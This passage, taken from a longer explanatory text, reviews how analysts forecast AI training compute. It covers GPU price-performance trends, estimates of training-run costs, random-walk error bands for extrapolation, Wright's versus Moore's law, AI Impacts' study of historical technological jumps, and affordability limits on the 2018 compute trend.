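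The long-run figures come from four older datasets in which AI Impacts documented serious faults. Two of them, one by the economist William Nordhaus and one by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, show tenfold growth every five years, but they share Moravec's data, so they are not independent. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom provide better support, since they used a separate dataset and found tenfold growth every 5.6 years for instructions per second.

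The vertical axis of Nordhaus's chart also appears to be mislabelled, since its values differ from other sources by a factor of about ten million. If every value is wrong by the same factor, the logarithms all shift by the same amount, which changes the intercept a but not the slope b. His growth rate could therefore still be right, even though prices read off the chart would be wrong.

The fourth dataset was a Wikipedia table of the cost of a billion FLOP/s. Many of its entries had no citation, and only two were from before 1990. It implied a long-run tenfold growth in FLOP/s per dollar about every four years. AI Impacts preferred Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 7.7 years, which used data from hundreds of machines from before 1990. According to AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs*, the table also seemed to mix theoretical peak speeds with measured ones. If newer entries gave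 peak speeds more often, the table would overstate the rate of progress.

The growth rate varies widely even in the good data. Nordhaus found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. The four-year figure comes mostly from the later period, so a forecaster who used it as a permanent rate would have been extrapolating from unusually fast growth.

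AI Impacts then tried to find out whether the fast rate had lasted, which required much better data. *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* explains that errors of a factor of 1,000 may do little harm to a trend spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but can hide half an order of magnitude of recent progress. The researchers struggled to find consistent speeds and prices, and often got an unbelievable answer and went looking for the mistake. AI Impacts warned that this process misses errors that produce believable answers.

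AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that peak speed per dollar for the best-value GPUs rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The researchers read this range off a chart rather than fitting a line. The rise seemed to be somewhere between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full one in ten. As a check, they used archived price lists from Passmark, a company that runs its own speed tests, and found a tenfold improvement every 12 years. *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, also from AI Impacts, found that the lowest GPU price for a given speed fell by about 17% a year, or tenfold in 12.5 years. That result leaves out the first data point, from 2007, which the researchers suspected wasn't the cheapest hardware of its time.

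In a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found faster progress than AI Impacts had, partly because of the choice of chips. For the top GPUs at each date, they found tenfold growth in 9.8 years, just outside AI Impacts' range. GPUs typically used in machine learning research improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* later gave doubling times of 2.1 years for such chips and 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

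The measured growth rate also depends on the number format. AI Impacts' headline figure for 2011–2017 and the 2.1-year doubling time both refer to 32-bit arithmetic, so they miss the gain from AI training's move to the faster 16-bit format. Prices in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* show how much difference this can make. NVIDIA's P100 cost $5,699 in 2016 and could perform 19 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second. The A100 cost $15,000 in 2020 and could perform 312 × 10^12. Performance per dollar improved 6.2-fold in 3.9 years, a rate of tenfold in about five years. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and the prices aren't adjusted for inflation. Some of the gain also came from circuits and formats that NVIDIA could introduce only once.

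Most of these series use the price of a chip at launch. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, divides speed by launch price and includes only GPUs used to train notable AI models or designed for machine learning. It leaves out Google's TPUs. A launch-price series shows the performance per dollar available from each new GPU, even if few people bought it.

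Epoch AI now averages performance per dollar across chips, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. In the first quarter of 2023, they spent $0.76 billion on A100s, $1.83 billion on the newer H100 and H200, and $1.19 billion on other chips. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the three groups scored 0.63, 0.80 and 1.28, for a weighted average of 0.92. In the second quarter the average fell to 0.87, because the H100 and H200's share of spending rose from 48% to 63% and the other chips offered less performance per dollar than before. The average can therefore fall even while A100s and H100s get slightly cheaper.

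By this measure, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. But it was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips became the bulk of new spending. Steady growth of 49% a year would multiply it by 3.3 in three years, noticeably more than that doubling.

A regression can exaggerate growth that comes all at once. Suppose a series stays flat for eighteen months, doubles in a single jump, and then stays flat for another eighteen. It has grown by 26% a year on average, but a least-squares line through it rises by 41% a year, because the low points all come early and the high points late. Whatever the exact cause in Epoch's case, the 49% depends heavily on one change of chip generation, so it isn't good evidence that progress has sped up permanently since the 2010s.

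*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that growth is accelerating. It fits a curve that bends upward on a logarithmic chart to data going back to about 1900, and gets a current doubling time of 0.93 years. That is little more than half the doubling time Epoch has measured since 2023, even with the Blackwell jump. The paper argues that studies of recent decades find slower growth because they cover only one type of hardware, such as GPUs, which improves quickly and then levels off until something better replaces it. But the curve depends on slow growth in the early years, where the evidence is poor. AI Impacts found that one dataset showed tenfold growth about every 20 years before the 1940s, while Nordhaus measured a decline.

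### What a training run costs

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so researchers estimate it from the hardware. The purchase price alone would be too high, since the chips are still useful afterwards. Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, counted only the value that the hardware loses during training, known as its amortised cost, and added the cost of electricity. They assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which newer ones improve, which they took to be r = 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

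amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10.

A chip loses value at a continuous rate of r × ln 10, or about 0.32 per year, so after one year it is worth 72% of its purchase price. A 90-day run that starts at that point uses up 0.72 × (90 / 365) × 0.32, or 5.7% of the purchase price. GPT-4's training run cost an estimated $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity, a similar share (5%) of the roughly $800 million its hardware cost to buy.

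The alternative is to multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider. This is simpler, but the rental price includes the provider's profit, and large developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals. On average, cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those from the amortised method.

Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with reported costs for only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, which is above both the rental estimate of $1.5 million and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. The final training run for BLOOM-176B cost roughly $1.2 million, judging by its share of the project's energy use, and this fell between the two estimates. The researchers prefer the amortised method for frontier models, but neither comparison shows that it is more accurate for such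 models. They consider amortised estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs.

The growth rate depends much less on the method:

| Cost measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| The same, without TPU-trained models | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |

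All three rows apply the top-ten rule to models from late 2015 to the end of 2023. A rental price that is always twice the amortised cost gives the same slope. Using a depreciation rate of 0.10 instead of 0.14 lowered costs by 15% on average but had no significant effect on their growth.

Models trained on Google's TPUs do affect the slope. Google doesn't sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what each one cost the company. They calculated about $2,200 to $2,650 from manufacturing costs and about $9,800 to $12,100 from the prices of comparable GPUs, and settled on roughly $5,000.

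These estimates cover only the final run. For four models, including GPT-4, the researchers also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total. GPT-4's estimated hardware cost was $40 million for the final run and about $90 million for the whole development process.

An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), found that training costs grew 3.1× a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) across 124 models, but only 1.6× a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) for large-scale ones. The slower rate for large models was again due in large part to the expensive AlphaGo systems near the start of the series, which made later models look less exceptional. Epoch has since replaced this study.

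The cost of AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than the cost of training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems rose 1.9× a year from 2019 to 2025. Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4× a year, so each one uses up more of the hardware's value. Together these rates imply that training costs grow 2.7× a year, which is within the interval for the 2.4× estimate. The paper also attributes part of the difference to research staff, but the 2.4× figure doesn't include them.

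Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. This is above the top of the interval for the 2.4× estimate, but within the interval for models trained without TPUs.

### Dividing compute growth by price-performance growth

The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. If all three grow steadily, their growth rates obey the same rule:

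growth of compute = growth of spending × growth of price-performance.

Epoch's current figures imply that spending is growing by 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4× a year, close to the separate estimate of 3.5×. In logarithms, the same calculation is 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53 orders of magnitude a year.

The match is reassuring but a weak test. The uncertainty in compute growth alone, 4–6× a year, allows spending growth anywhere from 2.7× to 4×. If price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found, spending would grow 3.6× a year, which agrees with Epoch's estimate about as well. The two inputs also cover different periods, since the compute rate starts in 2020 and the price-performance rate in 2023. And the cost estimates aren't fully independent of the compute estimates, because when Cottier and colleagues didn't know a model's chip-hours, they could calculate them from its training compute.

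The rule also assumes that developers use their chips equally well every year and keep them equally long. Epoch AI's 2023 study stated both assumptions, setting utilisation at 35% and chip life at two years. If utilisation rises, each dollar buys more compute than expected from chip prices, and spending grows more slowly than the calculated rate. In that study, subtracting the growth of price-performance from that of compute gave spending growth of 0.58 orders of magnitude a year (3.8×), while a direct fit to the cost estimates gave 0.51 (3.2×). The two calculations used different samples of models, which is enough to produce a gap of that size.

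The same rule helps explain why Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4× a year, while Epoch now finds 3.5×. They assumed that chips improve 1.38× a year, which implies that compute in their sample grew about 3.3× a year. That is also Epoch's rate for top-ten models after 2018 with the AlphaGo systems included. Much of the gap in cost growth may therefore come from the choice of models and years, rather than from a recent surge in spending.

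On Epoch's current figures, training compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. Cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of that growth (0.17), and higher spending for the rest. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. Douglas and Verstyuk, however, estimated the total stock of computing power in the United States and found that falling prices explained almost all of its growth, because investment rose much more slowly. Their series is therefore a poor guide to the compute of the largest AI models, which has grown mainly because developers spend several times more on training each year.

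## Projecting a trend forward: error bands and sudden jumps

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5× a year, with a confidence interval of 4–6×. Over four years, growth at those rates would multiply compute by between 256 and 1,296. That range is too narrow for a forecast's error band because it reflects only uncertainty about the average growth rate. A prediction interval must also allow for events in the years ahead, such as a chip shortage or a developer that suddenly outspends its rivals, which would make the forecast miss by some amount even if the average rate were known exactly.

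How far a forecast misses depends on whether the effects of such events last. A regression line treats them as temporary. If this year's largest model is far above the line, the forecast for next year's is still close to the line. In a random walk, each year's growth starts from wherever the previous year ended, so one unusual year shifts every later value.

### The random-walk formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the random walk to the costs of technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K:

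log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock.

The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times that average.

The error of this forecast has two sources. Each yearly change has variance K², so the average of m changes has variance K²/m. Multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. Each future year also brings a new shock with variance K², for a total of K²τ. Future shocks are independent of those in the data, so the variances add up:

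error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

A confidence interval for the slope covers only the τ²/m term. It leaves out the τ term, which accounts for future shocks and is larger whenever the forecast horizon (τ) is shorter than the span of past data (m).

Suppose a series has yearly noise of K = 0.3 orders of magnitude, and a forecaster uses six yearly changes (m = 6) to look four years ahead (τ = 4). Then τ + τ²/m = 4 + 16/6 = 6.67, and the standard error is 0.3 × √6.67, or about 0.8 orders of magnitude. That is a factor of six in either direction. The uncertainty of the slope alone would give 0.5 orders, or a factor of three.

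The same inputs give these errors at other horizons:

| Years ahead | Slope uncertainty only | Slope and future shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| 2 | 1.8× | 3.1× |
| 4 | 3.1× | 6.0× |
| 6 | 5.4× | 11× |
| 10 | 17× | 35× |

If compute grew at a central rate of 5× a year, it would rise 625-fold in four years. With K = 0.3, a band of one standard deviation either side runs from about 105-fold to 3,700-fold. That band should contain only about two thirds of outcomes, yet it is much wider than the 256-fold to 1,296-fold range from the 90% interval for the slope. More data would help only a little. With twenty yearly changes instead of six, the four-year error would still be a factor of 4.5, and no amount of data could bring it below four.

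The formula assumes the forecaster knows K, but with a short series K is also an estimate. Farmer and Lafond showed that the average squared error, measured against the estimated K, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). For six yearly changes this factor is 5/3, which raises the typical error in the example from 0.8 to 1.0 orders of magnitude. The errors then follow Student's t distribution, where extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. A 95% prediction interval for the example extends about a hundredfold in each direction.

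The example assumes a K of 0.3, which is high compared with Farmer and Lafond's estimates. Their values, converted to orders of magnitude, are 0.07 for solar modules, 0.10 for transistors and 0.17 for DRAM, a type of computer memory. Of the 53 technologies they tested, only DNA sequencing, at 0.36, was noisier than the example. Using the K for transistors reduces the four-year error from a factor of six to a factor of 1.9.

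K is hard to estimate for the largest AI training runs because there are few record-setting models and some of the estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A random-walk forecast also starts from the latest value instead of a fitted line, so any error in that value shifts the whole forecast.

### Testing the formula on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting, which means fitting the model to the years before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used five yearly changes for each fit and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could pool steady technologies with erratic ones.

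The errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter θ, the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the following year's change. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the distribution of the errors and, at almost every horizon, their size. In the example above, this autocorrelation would widen the four-year error from a factor of six to nearly a factor of ten, even with K known.

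They set θ to 0.63 because that value fitted the forecast errors. When they estimated θ from each series and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which their test of the error distribution rejected. Overfitting is unlikely with one parameter and thousands of forecasts, and the individual estimates come from very short series. Still, the gap between the two values may mean that the higher one partly reflects errors with some other cause.

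Some of the technologies changed their rate of progress during the period. The model does not account for such breaks, but the results include the errors they caused. Forecasts improved as the researchers increased the number of yearly changes in each fit from four to sixteen, which suggests most of the rates were fairly stable. They found a similar pattern with up to 35 yearly changes, although only five technologies had long enough records for that. Longer series are less useful for training compute, because those that start before 2010 mix two very different growth rates.

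Hindsight may make the results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost had fallen significantly, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Even among the remaining 53, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the bias was not statistically significant for horizons of up to 11 years.

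Most of the technologies in the sample are also unlike AI. About three quarters are chemicals and metals, and only four are electronic hardware. All but a few of the series measure costs or prices rather than some other kind of performance. The results therefore support extending the trend in chip price-performance more than the trend in training compute, which has grown mostly through higher spending. Production is more similar to spending. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth.

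Production of a new technology often follows an S-curve, growing fast at first and later leveling off. Forecasting with an S-curve is still difficult because the ceiling is hard to estimate before growth slows. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting emissions. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, similarly criticize most energy-economy models for overestimating the cost of renewables, and instead use forecasting methods backtested on more than 50 technologies.

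### Moore's law or Wright's law

So far, the forecasts have extended costs along the calendar. Researchers in this field call that Moore's law, using the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The alternative is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. With t for time and x for everything produced so far:

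Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w).

Wright's law is often interpreted as learning by doing, with manufacturers finding savings as they gain experience. In Moore's law, progress depends only on time, regardless of how much anyone produces.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws by testing how well each would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did slightly worse, mainly at long horizons. A law based on annual production did worse at short horizons. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent errors on data it hadn't been fitted to, so the researchers removed it from the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies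 as between laws.

Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. If it grows at a steady rate g, it doubles at regular intervals, so a constant percentage saving per doubling becomes a constant percentage saving per year. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's exponent w then equals a/g, where a is the yearly rate at which cost falls. Solar modules fit this formula closely in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). Module prices fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318, so w = 0.121 / 0.318 = 0.38. Fitting Wright's law directly also gives 0.38, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23%.

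Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, from 0.318 to 0.159. Moore's law would still predict that the price falls by 11% a year, to 30% of its starting level after ten years. Wright's law would predict a fall of about 6% a year, to 55% of the starting level. If production grew faster than before, Wright's law would predict the lower price.

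Such differences rarely show up in historical data, because a cumulative total smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly better, even though they gave it an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production. In practice, anyone using Wright's law to forecast the cost in a given year must also forecast production, and errors in that forecast can easily cancel the small gain. The three studies drew mostly on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate samples would provide.

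Even a good fit to Wright's law doesn't show that production lowers costs, since lower prices also increase demand. The Second World War offers a way to separate cause and effect, because governments bought weapons for military reasons. American military production also rose and then fell, so it didn't follow a steady time trend (INET Oxford seminar notice). *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used a large collection of wartime data and attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to progress that would have happened anyway.

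If computer chips behave similarly, a forecast that projects price-performance as a function of time depends on chip production continuing to grow at its past rate. A fall in AI investment would then reduce compute in two ways, since developers would have less to spend and chips would get cheaper more slowly.

### How AI Impacts measures jumps

A random walk with normally distributed shocks allows for good and bad years but makes very large jumps extremely unlikely. This was adequate for the costs Farmer and Lafond studied, where they found little evidence of more extreme errors than the model predicts. AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, mostly in records such as the tallest building or the fastest ocean crossing.

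AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project substantially updated in April 2020, measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that it delivered at once:

size of jump = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last data point.

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, and only five have passed, so the jump equals 95 years of progress. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.

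AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a longer one "large". It calls a jump "robust" if the researchers judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. The robustness test is subjective, but it matters because a new point in a noisy or sparse series can be a century ahead of the best-fitting line without being very surprising.

The update by Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that caused large robust jumps, five that caused moderate robust ones, and 48 that caused jumps too unclear to count as robust. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of the post and 38 in its summary, and AI Impacts uses 38 for its statistics. These are the ten events, with AI Impacts' estimates of the jumps:

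| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
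| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Large robust jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, and accounted for 14% of total progress in an average trend.

Neither figure is an estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the project gathered around ninety suggestions of sudden progress, many from members of the public who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. AI Impacts also offered a bounty for examples.

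Suppose 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people are ten times as likely to suggest one of those as one of the other 950. Their suggestions would then include 500 trends with a jump for every 950 without, so 34% would have a jump, although the true share is 5%. Because of this bias, AI Impacts treats its 32% as a loose upper bound on the share for an arbitrary trend. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts examined some trends over only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

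The yearly rate is harder to interpret. On average, each trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or a 1% chance of one per decade. The selection of trends makes this figure too high. But some of the series cover thousands of years with little data, and most of the jumps AI Impacts found came after 1800, so the average could also be too low for a modern technology.

### The *Great Eastern*: the size of a jump depends on the curve

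Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, the *Great Eastern*, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long data series for the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. These are a reasonable substitute because, three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of any kind was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships.

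On an exponential fit, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time in both weight and cargo capacity. That fit implies that ships had been growing by about 0.4% a year, a rate at which a fivefold increase takes 400 years. But the growth of warships had been speeding up, and a hyperbola fitted the data better. A hyperbola's growth rate rises with size, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, here the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 years ahead on one measure and 13 on the other.

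The hyperbola also limits how many years ahead of the trend a ship can be. It predicted ships of unlimited size about a decade after the *Great Eastern*, so no ship built at that time, however large, could have been much more than a decade ahead. A jump of only a few years on such a curve is therefore weak evidence of smooth progress. The curve also failed soon afterwards. By Grace's account, on many measures it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years and never filled its cargo holds.

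Neither fit would have given a shipbuilder in 1860 a useful forecast. The ship was an extreme outlier from the exponential trend. It appeared about when the hyperbolic trend predicted, but that trend then greatly overestimated what came next.

### Transatlantic flight: a jump made of steady progress

Until the end of the First World War, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber. They averaged 106 knots (122 miles per hour) over about 16 hours, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

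Aircraft had not suddenly become faster. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been six years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. Even that overstates its lead, because it compares the aeroplane's top speed with a liner's average over a whole voyage.

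The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplane speeds rose from 30 to 122 miles per hour in 16 years, an average improvement of about 9% a year. All of that progress appeared at once in the record for crossing the Atlantic, when aircraft first had enough range.

Grace explains the jump in speed from the intercontinental missile of 1957 in a similar way. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be very fast to go far. It needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, while the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series of crossings flew at 288 knots. The first missile able to make the crossing was therefore bound to beat that record by a factor of more than twenty. A forecaster could have predicted the jump from the speed of rockets, but not from the record for crossings alone.

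A forecaster can guard against this kind of surprise by plotting the challenger separately from the record holder and marking the threshold the challenger must reach to compete. This works only for challengers that already exist. For example, nobody could have extended a trend in the explosive power of nuclear weapons before 1945, because no such trend existed yet.

### Criticisms of the jump study

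One criticism is that the results depend on judgement, which made a large difference in the case of the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts sometimes classified the same trend as linear at one date and exponential at another. All ten trends it classified this way had jumps, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have them. Some of the jumps may therefore have appeared because the researchers fitted the wrong curve. Grace concedes that the data are unreliable in places and that further work would change many details, but she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three. Her estimate doesn't cover the 48 jumps that AI Impacts considered unclear.

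Another objection is that many of the jumps were in measures of little practical importance. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace's figures partly support this objection. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The three measures closest to overall value had no jumps, though they were also the hardest to quantify. Nuclear weapons clearly mattered, but it is uncertain whether they made explosives more cost-effective.

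Sudden jumps matter for forecasts of AI compute because the size of the largest training run is much more like the size of the largest ship than like the average cost of a product. A single developer with unusual ambitions can set the record. In AI Impacts' data, trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, compared with an average of about two.

Measuring jumps in years also hides some that would matter to a forecaster. A fivefold jump equals 400 years of growth in a series that grows by 0.4% a year, but only one year in a series that grows by 5× a year, which is too few for AI Impacts to count. Training compute would have to jump about ten-million-fold to be ten years ahead of its trend and be counted. AI Impacts could therefore find no jumps in a fast-moving AI trend even if one model had used a hundred times the expected compute.

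The study may also be too strict about the printing press. AI Impacts didn't credit it with a robust jump because the data on book production have only one point every 50 or 100 years, but the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after printing began. Changes in growth rate like this may matter more to forecasters than the jumps themselves. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't assume that the trend will continue from the new level at its old rate.

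AI Impacts has become less confident that jumps are rare. Its earlier page on artificial general intelligence, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, described jumps of more than about ten years as rare and listed around five verified examples. It concluded that the default chance of a jump in any particular case was quite low, and found the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. By 2020 Grace considered jumps more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but later found many in places where she wasn't looking.

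The study contains little direct evidence about AI, and Grace notes that it covers only two AI trends. The strength of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, but that trend was just two years old.

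## Checking whether a trend can be paid for and supplied

An extrapolated trend can reach levels that nobody could afford or build. To check for this, forecasters work out what continuing the trend would cost in each future year and compare it with the largest budget anyone might provide. They can do the same for chips, electricity and other inputs. This gives a date by which growth must have slowed, though it may slow much earlier.

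### OpenAI's trend and Carey's sum

*AI and compute*, published by OpenAI in May 2018, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero had taken 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

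OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. It believed the largest training runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their AI chips for inference and could switch some to training. OpenAI accepted that cost and physics would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident this would happen soon.

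Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for AI Impacts, estimated how long anyone could pay for such growth. Carey roughly estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including preparatory experiments. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but he assumed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of those prices.

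Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute, the figure in the original wording of OpenAI's post, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. At that rate, compute rises tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of computing was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

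The richest possible buyer was probably the US government. It had spent about 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project and 0.5% a year on NASA during the Apollo programme, so Carey set the limit at 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. That is 20,000 times $10 million, or 4.3 orders of magnitude:

4.3 × 1.13 years = 4.9 years, and 4.3 × 1.39 years = 6.0 years.

The trend therefore had to end by about 2023 or 2024. A private company would reach its limit sooner. Carey assumed it could spend at most $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, so the trend could last 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years, so his full range was 3.5 to 10 years.

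Carey's formula mistakenly treats tenfold growth every 0.97 years as 0.97 orders of magnitude a year, when it is 1 / 0.97 = 1.03. With the correct value, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach $200 billion in 4.5 to 5.5 years. The difference is small. Even a tenfold error in the starting cost or the budget would move the date by little more than a year, so very rough estimates are enough to check affordability when costs grow this fast.

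Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing types of hardware. Carey called this bold, because private companies would already have fallen behind the trend by then. He stressed that his dates were upper bounds. He also compared the trend with estimates of the brain's computing power. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post about his analysis, added that companies might keep their research budgets roughly constant, and that nobody had the data to tell whether growth had already departed from the trend.

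### Three years with less than one doubling

Growth in training compute had almost stopped. The 2021 forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017, and GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020. To return to the trend, a developer would have needed about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, which the post estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

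GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, less than a thousandth of Carey's limit for a private company, so the trend broke long before developers ran out of money. Commenters on the post suggested that disruptions in chip supply had played a part, or that developers needed a reason to spend so much on one model. One asked what anyone had earned to cover "the first 5-12 million dollar tab".

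### CSET's forecast of January 2022

Nine months later, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*. In it, Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. Their own figures fit this claim poorly. On the day of GPT-3's release, their trend line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, over five times what GPT-3 had used. At a doubling every 3.4 months, that puts GPT-3 eight months behind the trend.

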